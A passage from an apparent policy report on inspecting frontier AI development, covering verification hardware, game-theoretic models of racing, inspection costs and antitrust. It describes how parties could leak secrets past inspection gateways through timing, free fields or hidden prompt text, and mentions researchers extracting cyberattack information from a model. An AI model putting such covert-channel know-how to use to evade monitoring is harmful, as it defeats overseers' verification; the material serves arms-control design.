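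These cases show that the problem is real, but not that it explains most failures. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they also had other causes. Even if protecting secrets makes a deal possible, rivals may still not want one. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes such as a new leader or social unrest can make them more willing to sign.

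### Does the argument apply to data centers?

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be mild where sites are large and few, belong to civilian firms, and contain few other secrets. A large commercial data center meets the first two conditions but not the third. Inspectors there may need to check something that is itself secret, whereas inspectors at a missile factory were looking for an object they couldn't carry away.

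How severe the conflict is depends on the question inspectors have to answer:

| Question | What inspectors need | What else they might learn | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at a declared civilian site? | A visit and serial numbers | Capacity, layout and weak points | Mild |
| Are the chips training a model? | Power or network sensors | How busy the site is | Mild, if the sensors report little else |
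| Which model ran, and for what? | Weights, code, prompts and outputs | Almost everything of value | Severe without technical protection |
| Is there a hidden cluster on a military base? | A search of the base | Weapons, plans and defenses | Severe |

So the argument is weakest for chip counts and strongest for rules about how people use AI. It is also strong for small clusters, since 16 chips could be in almost any military building. States could exempt their bases from inspection, but a state that wanted to cheat could then hide its chips there.

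*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to limit a technology's military uses but keep its valuable civilian ones. A ban on all large AI data centers would be much easier to check than a ban on certain uses, because inspectors would never have to read a prompt, but it would also sacrifice far more of AI's civilian benefits.

The model is too optimistic about AI deals in one respect, because it assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and power sensors do produce false alarms.

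### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under rules that limit what inspectors may see, copy or take away. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers restrict their yearly auditors' notes and require the auditors to read documents on the premises. It would give developers less room to restrict an IVO.

Rival states would need stricter rules. Baker and colleagues suggest having guards trusted by the operator search inspectors for storage devices as they leave, and using a metal enclosure to block radio signals. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the operator already runs that risk with its own staff. Cankaya suggests that the operator could require each inspection team to include people from diverse backgrounds, so that members would watch one another.

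Searching inspectors can't erase what they remember, so managed access works well for counting chips but badly for reading code, where a glance at the right page may be enough to learn a secret.

States can also reduce the risk to secrets by choosing where to build AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping them away from military installations and from data centers that do other work. Harack and colleagues note that a state can do this on its own before any treaty exists. Doing so would make later inspections safer at little cost, at least for new sites.

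### Sensors outside the machines

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. A sensor that measures the current in a data center's power cable can similarly indicate whether chips are training a model, without reading any weights or prompts. The inspected side needs assurance that the sensor sends out only the agreed answer. In Cankaya's design, the sensors that check for hidden radio links send the inspecting side nothing but an alarm.

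Outside sensors also take less time to introduce than new features inside AI chips. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months of focused work, while new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's supply. However, inspectors can't learn from such a sensor which model ran or whether the use was permitted.

### Letting each side trust its own chips

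A computer has to read the secret data to answer those questions, and the two sides have to agree on whose computer to use. An American company wouldn't trust a Chinese chip with its weights, and Chinese inspectors wouldn't trust an American chip to report accurately. Nobody can fully check an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary.

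Their answer extends network taps that send inspectors only hashes and let them ask for samples of the data later. In their design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Every cable between the data center and the outside world passes through a gateway, which computes the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, sends the gateway's hash output to both the inspectors and the operator, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors are sent nothing else.

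Either side might smuggle out information by varying the gaps between packets of data, or by hiding it in technical fields whose values a computer can choose freely. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers. Both sides generate these numbers together through a "coin-flip" protocol, so neither can choose them to encode a message.

The design doesn't stop an operator from hiding a message in the text of an ordinary prompt, which the gateway doesn't change. Guards also have to make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

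### A jointly verified data center

Harack and colleagues propose examining the samples in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The operator would send in encrypted samples of its records, and the inspecting side would send in its tests. The computers would first check that the samples match the earlier hashes, then run the tests and release only the results, so that neither side could see the other's data.

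Cankaya would keep confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the operator's facility and put the evaluation computers in a sealed room there. This reduces the risk of theft in transit, and no host government could seize several countries' secrets at once. But the inspecting side would have to trust equipment on its rival's territory, so it would need constant physical monitoring. Rivals would probably prefer the sealed room if they fear theft more than tampering, and a neutral site otherwise.

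In either place, the size of the answer limits how much can leak. If each check returns only "pass" or "fail", it reveals at most one bit. At 10,000 checks a day, stealing a 200-gigabyte model would take about 440,000 years. But a 1,000-character description of a new algorithm is only about 8,000 bits, so a dishonest test could in theory leak it within a day. The operator therefore needs to check the tests too. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but they concede that these may never be perfect.

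AI might eventually do some of this work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could review sensitive material and disclose only its conclusion. Both sides would first have to trust that system, which is difficult when the inspection is meant to determine whether AI systems are safe.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Several parts of such a system exist, but nobody has put them together:

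| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Managed access | In use in arms control and in some inspections of AI companies |
| Optical splitters and hashing | Ordinary technology |
| Chips that keep data confidential during computation | Available, but a rival state may not trust the manufacturer |
| Current sensors | Tested on a single real chip by Kimpson and others |
| Exact re-running of inference | Researchers have built software for it |
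| Gateway for all of a data center's traffic | Design only |
| Sealed evaluation room | Working draft |
| Neutral, jointly verified data center | Proposal that still needs a realistic plan |

The re-running software could let inspectors check results without relying on their rival's chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision an AI chip makes. If the operator also records how many requests the chip processed together, inspectors can check for an exact match, and a cheater can't blame a mismatch on rounding.

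The gateway may be the cheapest of the missing parts to try. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A system that rival intelligence services would trust is much further off, because they would first have to attack it repeatedly and fail. Scher and Thiergart expect that a treaty needed before then would depend heavily on low-tech methods. Inspectors could count chips at civilian sites under managed access, but they could do little to check which models the chips ran.

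## Calculating when inspection discourages cheating and racing

Inspection discourages cheating only if a party expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. How often inspectors have to catch violations therefore depends on what a cheater could gain and lose, and on what its rival is likely to do.

### The compliance inequality

Suppose a party gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors detect it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth on average:

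(1 − d) × g − d × L

Complying is worth zero on this scale, so a party that goes by the average complies when:

d ≥ g ÷ (g + L)

If g is 10 and L is 40, inspectors need to catch 20% of violations (10 ÷ 50). If L is only 5, they need to catch 67% (10 ÷ 15). Catching 30% of violations would be enough with the larger penalty but far too few with the smaller one.

With no penalty, inspectors would have to catch every violation. A penalty that nobody expects to face is almost as bad. If L is 40 but a cheater thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will impose it, the expected loss is 4 and the required detection rate rises to 71%. Making the penalty believable may be easier than catching more than three times as many violations.

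The inequality also assumes that a detected cheater loses what it gained. If it keeps the gain, it complies only when d is at least g ÷ L. When g is 10 and L is 5, no probability of detection is high enough. California's SB 53 can have this problem. A developer that saved $10 million by skipping the safety tests it had promised could pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation and still be $9 million ahead, leaving aside any damage to its reputation.

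False alarms make compliance less attractive, because an innocent party may suffer the penalty too. If that happens with probability f, the required detection rate becomes (g + fL) ÷ (g + L). With g at 10 and L at 40, a 20% chance of a false alarm raises the required rate from 20% to 36%. Heavy penalties therefore work best when inspectors confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it.

### Why a party that prefers restraint may still race

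A party's best choice also depends on its rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal pace or speed up by cutting back on safety. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

To put numbers into their model, suppose that getting AGI first is worth 10 and getting it second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, its chance is 70%. Any racing also costs both countries 3, because of the greater risk of catastrophe. The average payoffs are:

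| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | Country 6, rival 6 | Country 1.4, rival 4.6 |
| Country races | Country 4.6, rival 1.4 | Country 3, rival 3 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, and neither would then want to race, since racing would lower its payoff from 6 to 4.6. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, since it would get 3 instead of 1.4. With these payoffs, a country will race if it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that its rival will.

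Now suppose inspectors detect racing with probability d, early enough for the other country to speed up and restore even odds. A detected racer then gets 3 instead of 4.6, and the other country gets 3 instead of 1.4. A country will hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival will race below:

(1.4 + 1.6d) ÷ 3

At a detection rate of 80%, this is 89%. Inspection helps here even if nobody imposes a fine, because a country no longer has to race just in case its rival is racing secretly.

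The problem is harder if racing does only 1 unit of harm to each country instead of 3. A country then gets 6.6 by racing alone and 6 if both hold back. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3.4 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

Inspection can still make joint restraint stable. A country that cheats gains 0.6 if nobody notices and loses 1 if its rival notices and races too. The compliance inequality therefore requires a detection rate of at least 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%. The rival's threat to race is believable because it is better off racing than being left behind.

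### When the prize is too large

If being first is worth 100 instead of 10, a country that races alone gains 18.6 but still loses only 1 if its rival responds. Inspectors would then have to detect 95% of violations to deter racing. An outside penalty of 20 would reduce the required detection rate to 47%, but only if someone could impose it on a country that might be about to win. A country that expects AGI to protect it from punishment will ignore the penalty.

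A Lowy Institute commentary calls the worst version of this the "suicide region", where the United States and China both know that a system is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Something similar can happen between companies. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

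Restraint can also get harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because countries have less time left to benefit from cooperating. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, where countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each country in the prisoner's dilemma above picks one strategy and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable if holding back earns at least 0.07 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn at least 0.6 more.

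### Detection before the breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after it starts violating an agreement, to gain an advantage that others can no longer undo. Inspectors have to detect the violation early enough for others to respond within that time, so d in the compliance inequality should count only the violations they detect that early.

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting a violation each month and the other parties need three months to respond. If the breakout time is 12 months, inspectors have nine months to find the violation and a 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%, chance of finding it. If the breakout time is four months, they have one month and a 30% chance. When the inequality requires a 67% chance of detection, only the 12-month breakout time gives inspectors long enough to meet it.

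Inspectors can gain time by limiting how much computing power a cheater can use at once. With a tenth as many chips, a training run takes about ten times as long. But if the violation is copying finished weights, the breakout time may be only hours, so inspectors would have to prevent the copying.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how long firms can go without seeing each other's progress and still show restraint. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys its model.

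A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival can't close by racing later. If the lag is six months and the safe speed is half of full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

The longest lag that restraint can survive depends strongly on the danger. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that its rival's development reduces them by 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If firms discount future profits at 30% a year, the model's formula gives:

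| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to the safe speed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No lag is short enough |
| 5.5% | About 5 months |
| 7.5% | About 2.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that inspection matters most when firms see a moderate level of danger. If they see little danger, they will race even when they can watch each other closely, and if they see great danger, they can hold back without much monitoring. For cases in between, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing internal progress before deployment. Quick detection makes restraint possible, but the firms still have to agree on it, because a joint race remains an equilibrium at every detection lag in the model, meaning that neither firm would gain by slowing down alone.

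### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Information can also have the opposite effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assume that:

- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins.
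- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- Winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers it as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have μ = 2 and enmity 1, and neither knows either team's capability, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about five percentage points, but it would also create a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the benefit.

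If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risk to compensate. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 25%, while one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 75%.

If both capabilities are public, the gap between them determines the risk. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 1.0. The follower drops all precautions, which gives it a score of 1.0. To match that, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 0.9, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.9.

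Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in both rows when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but inspectors can't make a developer forget what it knows about itself. The last two columns are more relevant to compare, because inspectors who publish capabilities would move teams from knowing only their own to also knowing each other's. That change raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second.

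### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability:

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

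Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so it has less reason to take the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they learn they are close. In their main example, which has high enmity, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They illustrate these effects with historical races, but the races don't test the model because they chose one case for each combination of gap and secrecy.

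Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where progress is uncertain, and high when developers know how to turn more resources into better results. If so, publishing capabilities would become more dangerous as a race nears its end.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a small gap is dangerous. In their model, a very hostile state close behind the leader may use a technology before it is safe, as a gamble to get ahead.

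### Reporting compliance without revealing who is ahead

These results suggest that inspectors should report whether each party has kept to the agreement but not who is ahead. A rival learns from a simple pass that it has no need to race in self-defense, but test scores would also let it work out how much safety it would have to give up to win.

Some compliance checks also reveal how capable each party is. Inspectors can certify that every training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without disclosing how far below, but if they publish the number of chips at each site, they also reveal who could race fastest if the agreement collapsed. Publishing capabilities only when the gap is large wouldn't solve this problem, because when nothing was published, rivals would infer that the gap was small.

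Revealing capabilities can also help to enforce an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms agree on how advanced their models may be, so each must learn about the other's progress to check compliance. Each can also respond when its rival speeds up. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams choose a safety level once and have no agreement to enforce. Information about capabilities is therefore more likely to be useful if the parties have agreed on a limit and can respond in time to a violation.

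*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range. Negotiators might therefore need an estimate of the gap, which inspectors would keep confidential.

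Even information about compliance can encourage racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each rather stop if the other did, but learn of a stop only after a delay. Each firm also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that confirmation, neither stops.

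In one example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. Between 2.3 and 0.56 periods, they always race, and below 0.56 it is worth stopping first. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even though a larger one could help. A fixed deadline for both firms to stop would not remove the temptation to wait, but a penalty for missing it could.

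Public warnings can also reveal who is ahead. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI and can prove it. A warning helps others prepare defenses, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead.

Suppose 60% of such findings come from advanced laboratories, and a rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that a warning came from one. Issuing a warning is worth 2 to a laboratory, before subtracting the cost of preparing the report. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. In Ding's model, the rival then speeds up after 43% of warnings. If a subsidy raises that value from 2 to 3, laboratories issue more warnings, but the rival speeds up after 65% of them.

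Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the total risk, even though some rivals speed up, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident. A confidential channel can also make rivals less likely to respond to each public warning. An inspectorate could use such a channel to send technical details to the people who have to fix the problem.

### How little direct evidence there is

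Almost all of these results come from mathematical models, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse the effect of information. The available records of real AI development don't settle the question. Ding notes, for example, that these records can't show whether Anthropic's public warning about a model in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 participants who competed in pairs in a simple race. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

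The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In a later exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risk than those who were ahead, but this result was less reliable and was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete versions of the analysis.

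The first pattern fits the idea that evidence of a rival's restraint can slow a race, and the second fits the idea that revealing who is ahead can speed it up. But the experiment didn't vary what participants knew about each other, so it can't show how inspection would affect their choices. The setback also affected only the person who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm both sides. In a more direct test, some pairs would learn only whether their rival had played safely, others would learn only their rival's position, and an accident would set back both players.

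## Judging the effect on competition between companies

Inspection affects competition between AI companies because it costs money, delays releases, exposes secrets and changes what customers think of a product. It can also hold every developer to the same minimum standard, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to one that skips its safety tests. This shared standard is the main reason to expect less racing. The other effects can help or hurt a careful company, depending mostly on whether its rivals face the same inspection.

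### What an assessment might cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a full outside assessment of a frontier developer would cost. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson told a Senate hearing that the compliance costs of an earlier proposed rule were "staggering", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), but that rule was about AI and algorithmic pricing, not safety audits.

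Staffing gives a rough estimate of what an assessment would cost. If an IVO needs 20 people at $1 million each a year, and the developer spends the same amount on staff to answer their questions, the total is $40 million a year. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so assessments would cost it at most 1.2% of that spending. They would use up the entire budget of a start-up that spends $40 million a year.

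### A 30-day review and a three-month lead

Delay could cost a leading developer much more than the inspectors do. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and having the best model earns it an extra $10 million a day until the rival catches up. The lead is worth $900 million. The government then reviews the model before release:

| Who faces a review | Leader releases | Rival releases | Remaining lead | Cost to the leader |
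|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days | None |
| Only the leader, for 30 days | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days | About $300 million |
| Both, for 30 days each | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days | About $9 million |
| Only the leader, for 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | None | About $900 million |

If both companies face the review, the leader still gets its 90-day lead, but a month later. At a 12% yearly cost of capital, waiting a month for $900 million costs about $9 million. The last row matters because the voluntary federal review was originally going to last 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026).

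Fenwick, a law firm, makes a similar point about businesses that build products on frontier models. A delay that affects all of them equally doesn't change which ones are ahead. However, the executive order encourages developers to give "trusted partners" a model before its general release. A bank that gets the model a month before its competitors gains an advantage from the review, and everyone else can wait more than 30 days.

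The example also assumes that the developer can keep using the model while testers examine it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees would have only limited access to a model during the review under the White House framework that carries out the order. A developer that relies on its newest model to build the next one could then fall further behind schedule with every release. If it lost the full 30 days each time, a rival outside the framework would close the 90-day gap after three releases. Limiting internal use of unassessed models is good for safety, but it makes equal treatment of rivals more important.

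Anthropic has already faced an interruption that its competitors did not. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, after Amazon researchers had used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended access for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days, with new safeguards that some users said made it worse at coding.

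A review before release might have found the weakness before customers depended on the model. But Anthropic argued that other companies' models could have produced the same exploit, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If so, suspending one model did little for safety and mainly helped competitors. The treatment was not completely one-sided, since OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

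### Secrets and reputation

A leak can cost more than a delay. If an inspector's disclosure let the rival in the example catch up in 45 days instead of 90, the leader would lose about $450 million. Even a 5% chance of such a leak would cost $22.5 million on average, more than the assumed cost of the IVO's staff. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to want narrow access. A developer that is behind has less to lose and might gain from a competitor's leak.

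A favorable inspection report can also help a company sell its models to cautious customers such as hospitals. If some developers accept inspection, buyers may ask why the others refuse. This pressure from buyers rewards safety only if they can tell a strict inspector from a lenient one and every developer that wants an inspection can get one.

Investors care about predictability too. Bove reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to list their shares, and that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could hurt its plans to list. A company in that position may prefer a fixed review to a sudden order.

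### How a common minimum helps a careful company

In the 30-day example, a developer that chose to spend an extra month on testing would give up about $300 million. If a law made its rival do the same, the month would cost the developer about $9 million, which is about 97% less, without anyone being paid a subsidy.

Many people inside the companies want something like this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also said companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

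A legal minimum doesn't have this effect if a company can satisfy it with paperwork alone. A rival that files a test report without running the tests can release its model sooner, which leaves the honest company worse off than if there were no legal minimum. Inspectors therefore have to check first that companies took the costly steps, such as running the tests and fixing the problems they found.

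### Who supports inspection, and who opposes it

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI supported "parts" of the bill, so the endorsement doesn't show that the company accepts the bill's emergency powers or penalties.

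In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) reported that a leaked Anthropic draft bill put the company on the defensive in October.

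Some opponents fear bureaucracy. The investor David Sacks compared Amodei's proposals to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that the White House's private talks with companies are creating a de facto licensing system.

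Smaller developers object more specifically to the secrecy of the review framework, which the administration agreed on with leading companies in August and does not plan to publish. Nolan reported that the public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners will be. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. That spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will switch to closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

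This complaint is justified, because a company can't prepare for a threshold it isn't allowed to read, and secrecy favors companies that were present when it was set. The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the criteria, the deadlines and a way to apply.

Safety groups mostly support mandatory inspection but consider the federal drafts too weak. In their September letter, ARI and its allies, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for standards set by the government and to let states go further than federal law.

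### Federal rules in place of state ones

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In June, the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors released an earlier draft that would have preempted, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft would turn today's floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors replied that it would move the main state requirements into federal law and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

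Supporters of preemption want one predictable standard. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) warns that a few states could otherwise set the rules for the whole country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar argument to the New York City Council against ten local proposals. Speaking for the Chamber in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) said that most small businesses in the state worried about a patchwork of AI and privacy laws.

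But small businesses mostly use AI rather than train it, and the June draft left state laws on use and deployment in place, so it would have done little for the companies in that testimony. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can afford to compare three or four state laws.

A rule's effect on competition depends less on who makes it than on whether it covers every rival. A state law can cover them all by applying to anyone who sells in the state, so preemption helps only if the federal replacement is at least as strong and takes effect promptly. If preemption began on the first day, companies might be under neither state rules nor a working federal inspection until the first IVO report, which could take two years. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until inspectors begin to enforce its federal equivalent.

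### Do audits entrench large companies?

Critics accuse large developers of asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Anthropic, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A company's motive doesn't determine what a rule would do, so it is better to look at who would pay for the rule.

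The FRONTIER Act's June draft put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the July text's size tiers, a start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would need neither an IVO nor a yearly audit. The largest companies would therefore pay direct inspection costs that smaller competitors avoid, which is the opposite of what critics fear. Critics have a stronger case in the EU, where the AI Act's compute threshold has no such tiers.

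Lawfare reports, however, that startups say revenue thresholds don't spare them the burden. One reason might be that large customers ask every supplier for the same audit, whatever the law requires. Fenwick warns that voluntary federal terms may spread this way into government procurement and private contracts. A growing company also has to build its records and controls before it crosses a threshold.

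The cost of meeting standards can give large companies an advantage over smaller ones, but writing the standards can give them a bigger one. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If a regulator later made that score a condition of release, competitors would have to pass a test that these four companies wrote. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing draft standards for comment and offering small developers free government testing.

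### When cooperation looks like collusion

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that an illegal agreement among the companies makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

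The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding the pace together, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. They still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and showing that the companies publicly supported the same idea may not be enough.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' requests as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

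The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

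Safety may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damages.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

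| Arrangement | Do rivals bind one another? | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | No | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Indirectly | Moderate, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
| Companies sign a joint agreement to pause | Yes | High |
| A law requires a pause at a certain level of danger | No | Low |

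Private inspection makes this problem worse. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also give a plaintiff good evidence that the companies agreed to it.

A binding law mostly avoids the problem because, as Felstead explains, obeying it isn't a conspiracy. Each company deals with the regulator and doesn't need to negotiate with its rivals. Regulators should preserve this separation by stopping inspectors from passing one developer's release plans to another. This matters most for an organization such as METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

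In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the Department of Justice and the FTC, including quick answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another was open to an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

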